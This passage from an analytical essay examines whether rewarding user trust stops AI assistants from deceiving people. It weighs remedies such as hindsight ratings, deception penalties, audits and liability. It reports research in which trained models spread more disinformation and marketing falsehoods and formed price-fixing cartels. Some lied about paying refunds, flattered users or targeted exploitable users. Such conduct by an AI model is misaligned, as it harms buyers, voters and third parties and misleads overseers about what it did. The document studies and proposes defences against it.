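| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

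Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a material that wasn't in the product listing. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, although the figure in the news report was "at least 78".

The paper's abstract makes the effects sound larger than this. The 14 per cent rise it reports in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, or three or four more deceptive pitches in a thousand. The 6.3 per cent gain in sales reported alongside it came from the other training method. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became less truthful but won hardly any more sales, so it isn't clear that the audience was rewarding the false claims. The clearest case is Qwen's social media posts. After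 training, they won 57.5 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model's posts, and their rate of disinformation nearly tripled.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. Misrepresentation rose too little for many of them to have seen a false pitch, so most of this preference must have had another cause.

In this experiment the reward came from the audience's choices, so the people who might be misled could influence it, but only when choosing. Over a longer period, a seller might hear from a buyer who found that a watch case wasn't silicone. A voter misled by a campaign statement has no product to return, and a reader who remembers 80 deaths instead of 78 has lost too little to look for the source of the error. El and Zou point out that the public usually suffers this kind of harm, while the organization using the model pays only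 if a court finds it liable.

Price-fixing spreads costs in the same way. It relies on customers believing that the sellers are competing, but doesn't require telling them anything false. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes business simulations in which Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Opus 5 recognized at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements anyway, to divide up products or set minimum prices. A customer who pays ten cents too much for a can of cola as a result won't be able to tell.

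### When the victims are users too

More than a billion people use AI, so the van's buyer may well use the same assistant as its seller. A company that counted both people's trust would then record a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, which would favor honesty. This is the strongest of the objections, because it doesn't depend on the law or the user's moral scruples. But it does require buyers to discover the lie and blame the assistant, and they are more likely to blame the seller. If rewards are proportional to gains and losses, lying still earns a net reward unless at least a third of the buyers' losses come back as lost trust. If only half of all buyers use that assistant, at least two-thirds of those users' losses must come back this way.

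Even if every buyer did blame the assistant, the usual way of testing updates would miss the damage. Suppose each user sells one van and buys another, and a company gives 1 per cent of users a lying version of its assistant. Those users each gain 10 from their sale. Every user, in the test or not, has a 1 per cent chance of buying from one of them and losing 30, an average loss of 0.3. The test group averages +9.7 and everyone else −0.3, so the lying version looks better by 10, as it would in a test of any size. Yet once everyone has it, each user gains 10 as a seller and loses 30 as a buyer, a net loss of 20.

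Training also misses harm to other people if it credits each person's return visits only to the replies that person received. A company could avoid this problem by giving the new version to everyone in one region and nobody in another, so that most buyers and sellers are in the same group. This works for van sales, but less well when a supplier is abroad or when news spreads everywhere.

Overlap doesn't help at all when the assistant takes sides. If two sisters who have fallen out each ask it for advice, it can tell each one that she was right. Each then has a reason to trust it more, and neither apologizes.

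### Complaints

People who lose money can complain or sue. Suppose one deceived buyer in twenty finds out and recovers the full 30 from the van's owner. The owner then expects to pay 1.5 per buyer and still keeps 8.5 of the 10 gained from the lie. Compensation alone deters the lie only if more than a third of buyers claim it. If only one in twenty does, each claim would have to cost the owner more than 200, nearly seven times the buyer's loss, to deter the lie.

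A longer horizon helps here. A claim that arrives six months after the sale hardly affects a reward with a weekly discount factor of 0.5, but at 0.99 it keeps about 77 per cent of its weight. The owner would also have to blame the assistant, and probably would after losing money because of something it said. Complaints should therefore restore much of the incentive to be honest when one person bears a large loss, can prove who caused it, and can make the user pay. The van's buyer might meet all three conditions. The 100,000 people who each overpaid by 50 cents meet none of them, and an absent sister can't complain about a conversation she never sees.

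The agent may also handle the complaints. Across six of Andon Labs' competitive games, Opus 5 paid its customers just $8.54 in refunds, and some earlier Claude models lied about having paid refunds at all. TechRepublic warns that an agent with a hard business target may learn that complaints don't change the outcome. The business owner, who sees only the balance, would then not hear of any problem.

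Outsiders who deal with the same user repeatedly can protect themselves more simply by no longer believing the agent. If a supplier has heard three invented quotes from a shop's assistant, it can ignore the fourth even if that one is real, and the shop loses the discount it would have won. A reward with a long horizon would include that loss. But the supplier has to find out that the quotes were false, and a competitor's private quote is hard to check. This protection also depends on repeat dealings, and most people sell a van to a given buyer only once.

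### Whether users mind

A user who watches an assistant lie to a supplier might wonder whether it also lies to them. If people judged assistants by how they treat others, a lie to an outsider would reduce the user's trust after all.

The most direct evidence suggests the opposite. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants saw a series of each agent's past reports, then chose an agent to report die rolls for them. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people whose adviser only agreed with them rated it 6 to 9 per cent higher for moral qualities such as truthfulness and integrity, although they may not have realized that the adviser was being unfair to anyone.

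Neither result settles the matter. The die-roll agents couldn't betray the people who hired them, but an assistant that manages someone's savings could. A user who has to rely on the assistant's own account of what it did therefore has more reason to worry about its character than those employers had. But it may also be wrong to infer that an assistant that lies to outsiders will lie to its user. An assistant that has learned to please its user might lie only to other people, and the user would then be right to see the lies as loyalty.

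Users can also avoid finding out. A manager who tells an agent to cut costs and reads only the monthly total won't see it deceive a supplier. The dial experiment suggests that many people like not having to say how they want the profit made. The objection applies only to users who see the lie, mind it, and would give up the gain.

When participants had to write out instructions for the die-roll task, about three-quarters of the instructions asked for honest reports. After both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74 per cent said they would rather do it themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. An assistant that lied for everyone would therefore displease many of its users. But the therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to encourage bad habits only in the 2 per cent of users who rewarded it for doing so, and behaved well with everyone else.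 A commercial agent could similarly learn to lie for users who like the results and stay honest with those who would object, though nobody has yet tested this.

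## Rewards and checks that reach hidden deception

An assistant that lies only for users who like the results will keep earning their trust, no matter how long a period its reward covers. To correct it, a company needs information that those users lack or don't care about: how the advice turned out, what the facts were, how the users would have changed without the assistant, or what happened to other people.

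### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

A shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution can rate a chatbot's advice at the end of the conversation or after the television arrives. The early rating depends on what the shopper expects, and the chatbot can raise that rating by exaggerating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the rating until the user has seen a simulated outcome.

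The main experiments used a simulated shop. The chatbot sees the prices and features of three products, while the user, played by a larger language model, has to ask about them. After the user buys one or declines to, a *world model* (another language model) predicts what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K. The user says which of two conversations was better only after this prediction. The world model can make its prediction without reading the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by overselling the product.

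The researchers also scored each decision objectively. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that didn't meet the user's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on ratings given immediately after the conversation, simulated users' satisfaction was near the top of the scale, but the average score was −0.71. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on hindsight ratings raised the average score to 0.18. The average was still 0.12 when the same small model served as both chatbot and world model, which made the predicted outcomes less accurate.

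Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Participants talked to one version, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the model. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
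| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two versions about equally before they knew the outcome, so a company collecting only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one. The effect may also carry over to other tasks. On a test of spotting invented answers, the original model was right 57 per cent of the time. Training on immediate ratings in the shop lowered this to 50 per cent, while the version trained on hindsight got 58 per cent.

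Hindsight corrects only what the outcome reveals. Participants who bought nothing got no further information, and their decision scored 0 even if a suitable television was on offer. A chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would have gone uncorrected, much like the booking chatbot that talked users out of their trips. Buyers learned whether their television was suitable, but not whether a cheaper one would have been too, so they could easily fail to notice that they had overpaid.

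Showing users a longer stretch of consequences doesn't solve this. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator sees N further steps, the estimated difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With weekly steps, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a year of hindsight leaves a possible error of about 59 out of a maximum total of 100. Ten years leaves about 0.5. Simulation is a real advantage here because nobody has to wait ten years. But the proof assumes that the evaluator recognizes everything good or bad that happens in those N steps, and the career that someone gave up on an assistant's advice doesn't appear in any of them. A world model could simulate that career too, though a prediction about it would be much harder to check than a television's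 resolution.

Hindsight should help a user who has stopped checking, because the simulation shows them outcomes they would no longer look for. It doesn't help against slow changes in the user's preferences, because the method assumes these stay fixed. If the assistant has changed them, the user will give the hindsight rating according to the new preferences, as Bob would after becoming a conspiracy theorist. The van's owner would look back on the lie about the gearbox with satisfaction.

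### Penalizing false beliefs

A company can also subtract a penalty for deception from the reward, whatever the user thinks of the answer. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, base such a penalty on *belief misalignment*, which measures how far a conversation moves a listener away from the truth. Take a list of yes-or-no facts, and let φ be the true answers, each 0 or 1. Let b_start and b_end be the probabilities that the listener gives to "yes" before and after the conversation, and n the number of messages from the speaker. The score is

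(|φ − b_end| − |φ − b_start|)/n

where the vertical bars mean adding up the listener's errors over all the facts.

Suppose a house has neither a garage nor a garden, and a buyer starts out 50 per cent sure of each. The buyer's total error is 1. If two messages from the seller's assistant leave the buyer 90 per cent sure of the garage and 70 per cent sure of the garden, the error rises by 0.6 to 1.6, so the score is 0.3 per message. The assistant could get this score without saying anything false. For example, a remark that parking has never been a problem would add to the score if it made the buyer believe the house has a garage.

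Belief misalignment comes close to what people mean by deception. Twenty annotators rated how deceptive 60 dialogues were, and their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model on a task in which it persuades a buyer to come and see a house. The ordinary instruction-tuned Llama 8B scored 0.49 for belief misalignment, on a measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning over whole conversations, with the penalty, lowered the score to 0.11, which is the 77.6 per cent reduction in the paper's abstract. It also lowered the task reward from 0.53 to 0.40. The paper describes this as no significant sacrifice, but a company might consider a drop of about a quarter significant. Fine-tuning the model on filtered dialogues lowered misalignment only to 0.25 but kept the task reward at 0.52.

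Telling a model to be honest is easier but less reliable. An instruction to be accurate limited how well Costello and colleagues' models could promote conspiracy theories. But when Abdulhai and colleagues told a large Llama model to be truthful, it scored 0.75 on the house task, worse than every other model in the comparison.

The penalty works only if somebody knows φ. The researchers wrote the features of each house themselves and gave the true list to the language model that judged the conversations. A company could do the same when it has a record of the truth, such as the error message from a failed booking or the results of a software test. It has no such record of whether a user should leave a job, or who started a quarrel. If the judge doesn't know the answer either, the assistant can raise its reward by convincing the judge, as it would with a user.

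The measure also doesn't penalize the assistant for leaving a listener's existing false belief uncorrected. It subtracts the listener's starting error, so if a buyer wrongly assumes there is a garage and never hears otherwise, that error adds nothing to the score. Penalizing the final error instead would count these omissions, but it would also penalize the assistant for misconceptions about subjects that never came up.

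Still, this penalty covers more cases than hindsight does, because it doesn't depend on the user noticing anything and it can protect outsiders. In the house task, the model works for the seller and the penalty counts the buyer's false beliefs, which is the protection the van's buyer needed. In principle, the penalty could also detect a slow drift in beliefs if someone measured them over months instead of one conversation, but it can't detect a drift in what a person wants, because wants aren't true or false.

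### Limiting how far an assistant may change its user

Facts alone don't determine how much Alice should care about her health. For changes like hers, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that differ in whose ratings count and how much influence they allow.

The simplest remedy is a short horizon. If some kind of influence takes ten steps, an assistant trained on only five can't carry it out during training or be rewarded for it. But a short horizon doesn't prevent manipulation that works in a single step, such as clickbait. It also removes the best argument for rewarding trust, because future mistrust no longer deters lying. Shortening the horizon to prevent slow manipulation therefore makes ordinary lies more rewarding.

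Another objective scores each step by the preferences the user would have had at that point without the assistant. Bob would still dislike conspiracy theories without the assistant, so showing them to him would lose reward every time. But people's own preferences can favour harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it and would hate the life if he had it. Without the assistant he would go on dreaming of poetry, so an assistant scored by those preferences would push him into it and keep him there, however miserable he became. The objective would also keep Diana's trainer from ever nudging her, because without the trainer she would still be on the couch and against exercise.

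Under a stricter objective, the assistant must maximize ratings without any effect on how the user's preferences develop. This protects Derek, but in most of the paper's examples, the only policy that meets this requirement is to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is to allow influence that is *unambiguously desirable*. Take every version of the user that the assistant could bring about, including the present one, and let each judge the whole course of events by its own standards. A policy passes if all of them like it at least as much as they would like the assistant doing nothing. In symbols, if EU_θ(π) is the expected total rating of policy π by version θ, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, then

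EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

This standard blocks some manipulation that ordinary ratings reward. The user who became lonelier and more grateful gave higher ratings after being influenced, but both versions of that user preferred to be left alone, so the policy fails. The standard also protects Bob, because the version of him who dislikes conspiracies objects. But it forbids the trainer as well, because the Diana who is lying on the couch objects to being nudged, and one objection is enough.

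Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit influence that people wouldn't want or forbid too much, even though they assume that the designers already know how every version of a user would rate everything and what would turn one version into another. A company knows far less. It could withhold its assistant from a random group of customers to see how people change without it, but this would reveal only the average change, not how any particular user would have changed.

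Limits on influence could also help users who are losing the habit of checking. In this model, a person's cognitive state includes their beliefs, which can include how much they trust the assistant. A strict limit would stop an assistant from lulling users into checking less, but it would also stop an honest assistant from earning more trust. The limit doesn't protect people outside the conversation, because only the user's ratings count.

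### Auditors, outsiders and courts

An auditor can test for deception without relying on users to notice it, much as a mystery shopper takes a sound car to a garage to see whether the mechanic claims it needs repairs. For example, the auditor might make an assistant's booking tool fail on purpose and check whether the assistant admits the failure.

Suppose a deception gains the assistant 0.1 a week and users never catch it. The company audits 1 per cent of weeks, its auditors recognize the deception 80 per cent of the time, and each finding subtracts a fine F from the reward. Deception then pays only if

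0.1 > 0.01 × 0.8 × F

which means only if F is below 12.5. In training, the company can set F as high as it likes, so even rare audits could work. Mistakes by the auditors raise the price. If they also flag 30 per cent of honest answers, the honest assistant pays fines too, and F has to exceed 20.

Even a large penalty can't deter deception that auditors never recognize. Heavily penalizing only false bookings would make talking users out of their trips the better strategy, as the filter did in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Audits also work only if the assistant can't tell them from real conversations. This is hard to ensure, since Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned to identify exploitable users by whether they liked red or blue. A single planted question can't reveal slow influence. To detect that, an auditor would have to follow people for months and compare them with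 others who used a different assistant or none.

Outsiders can report harms that the user has no reason to mention. As with lost trust, lying about the van no longer increases the assistant's reward once that reward subtracts more than a third of all buyers' losses. The company should ask buyers whether what the assistant told them was true rather than whether they were satisfied, because a buyer who lost a fair negotiation is also dissatisfied. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model on such reports. The reports would be useless in the case of the sister in a family quarrel, because she doesn't know what the assistant said about her, and the company could hardly ask her without revealing that the user had discussed her.

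Liability, which makes someone pay for the harm, has helped in experiments but has not stopped overcharging. In Dulleck and colleagues' markets, it brought back trade, but sellers kept overcharging. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, found something similar in a single-round version of much the same market, where people bought from a language model. Told to maximize the seller's income, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always provided the cheap treatment when it could. Without any rules, it also billed for the expensive one. Under liability, it solved every problem but still charged the higher price every time.

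People's willingness to buy depended on the part they could see. Without any rules, 44 to 50 per cent of them bought from the model, depending on its training data, compared with about 77 per cent when it was liable. Under liability, a market with the off-the-shelf model realized 84 per cent of the possible gains from trade, the same share as a market with human sellers. But a group of buyers earned about 7.6 points in total from the model, compared with 10.1 from humans.

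Liability also works better in the laboratory than in practice, because the rules of the game made it impossible to leave a problem unsolved. Real courts act only after someone has noticed the harm, worked out who caused it and decided it is worth suing over. Those are nearly the same steps that kept p so low for users.

### Publishing the objective

A company could state what its assistant is trying to achieve instead of checking each answer. Erlei tested this in a further experiment that let human sellers delegate their decisions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and choose its objective from four options. Most sellers delegated. The most popular objectives were the seller's own income and the combined income of seller and buyer. About a fifth chose an objective that favoured equal incomes.

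| In markets without liability or other rules | Objective hidden | Objective shown to buyers |
|---|---|---|
| People who bought from any seller | 66% | 80% |
| Of those who bought, share choosing a self-interested model | 53% | 11% |
| Of those who bought, share choosing a model that valued combined income | 20% | 58% |
| Share of possible gains realized | 52% | 74% |
| Average income per buyer | 1.7 | 2.9 |

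While the objectives were hidden, the self-interested model attracted buyers with lower prices and then cheated them. Once buyers could see its objective, most avoided it. Even when every model was self-interested, disclosure raised buyers' average income from 1.2 to 2.1, although the share of people who bought anything fell from 70 to 56 per cent. Erlei estimates that letting sellers choose an objective and showing it to buyers raised efficiency by about 20 percentage points, and that liability raised it by about 35.

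All of this depended on the statements being true, which the researcher guaranteed. The sellers didn't know that buyers might see the objective, so they had no reason to pick a kind one to impress them. In a real market they would have a reason to, and Erlei expects consumers to treat such disclosures mostly as cheap talk unless regulation backs them up.

This experiment also differs from the case of an assistant trained on users' trust. Erlei's model got its objective from its instructions and acted on it, whereas a trained assistant acts on whatever its rewards reinforced, which may differ from its maker's stated purpose. It would therefore be more useful to disclose the reward than the stated purpose. Users who knew that an assistant's training had favoured return visits would have a reason to discount its invitations to keep talking.

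### The laboratories' written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic instead publish rules about how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal, and neither developers nor users can override this. If a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, the model should point out that the free plan may be enough. It should push back like a conscientious employee when a request runs against the user's interests. That version also added a section on respecting real-world ties, which discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. In December, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17.

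The Model Spec covers third parties less firmly. Models should consider their likely preferences when interpreting instructions, and should favour actions that disrupt non-users as little as possible. When a model acts as an agent, the spec forbids deception "unless explicitly authorized by applicable instructions". That exception matters for the van sale because the person who profits from the lie is one of the people giving instructions. Other rules, such as those against breaking the law, might still forbid the lie.

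Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including through white lies or false impressions created with true statements. The constitution also lists not deceiving third parties on a client's behalf among the standards of a good professional. These standards and its rule against fostering unhealthy reliance address, at least in writing, every kind of deception that a reward for trust would miss.

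Models may not follow such rules. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but the company also had a reward that favoured flattery, and it influenced the model more than the rule did. *SpecEval* (2025) cites this episode as evidence of a significant gap between what developers promise and what their models do. Claude Opus 5.5 misled its suppliers in Andon Labs' vending test months after Anthropic had published its constitution.

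The most systematic evidence comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which tested six models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. It also scored highest, at 89 per cent compliance, slightly ahead of the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they don't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise.

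The test's gaps matter more than its scores for hidden deception. Its prompts are short, simple conversations, though Guo and Wolfe plan to add longer ones, and OpenAI currently measures agents' behaviour with separate internal tests. Slow influence and fading scrutiny develop over many conversations, and most lies to suppliers and buyers come from agents, so a model could score 100 per cent on this test and still deceive people in all of these ways. The grader is also a language model reading a transcript, so it may miss an omission that leaves no trace there.

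### Which remedy reaches what

The table lists the remedies alongside the kinds of deception that users' trust can't correct. Many of the entries are inferences, because researchers have mostly tested these remedies on single purchases or short conversations.

| Remedy | Slow changes in beliefs and wants | Users who have stopped noticing | Costs to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight ratings | No, because the changed user gives the rating | Yes, for outcomes that the simulation shows | Only if outsiders give ratings too |
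| Penalty for false beliefs | Beliefs only, with measurements over months | Yes, if the judge knows the truth | Yes, if it counts outsiders' beliefs |
| Limits on influence | Yes, but they often block good influence too | Partly, at the cost of blocking earned trust | No |
| Audits | Only by following people for months | Yes, where the auditor knows the answer | Yes, if auditors play outsiders |
| Reports from outsiders | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if the outsiders find out |
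| Liability | Hardly, because the harm is so hard to prove | Only if the harm comes to light | Yes, for large losses that someone can prove |
| Published objectives | They warn users, if the statement is true | They give users a reason to check | Only if outsiders see them and can refuse to deal |
| Written rules | Existing tests are too short to tell | Existing tests are too short to tell | Agents have broken them in simulations |
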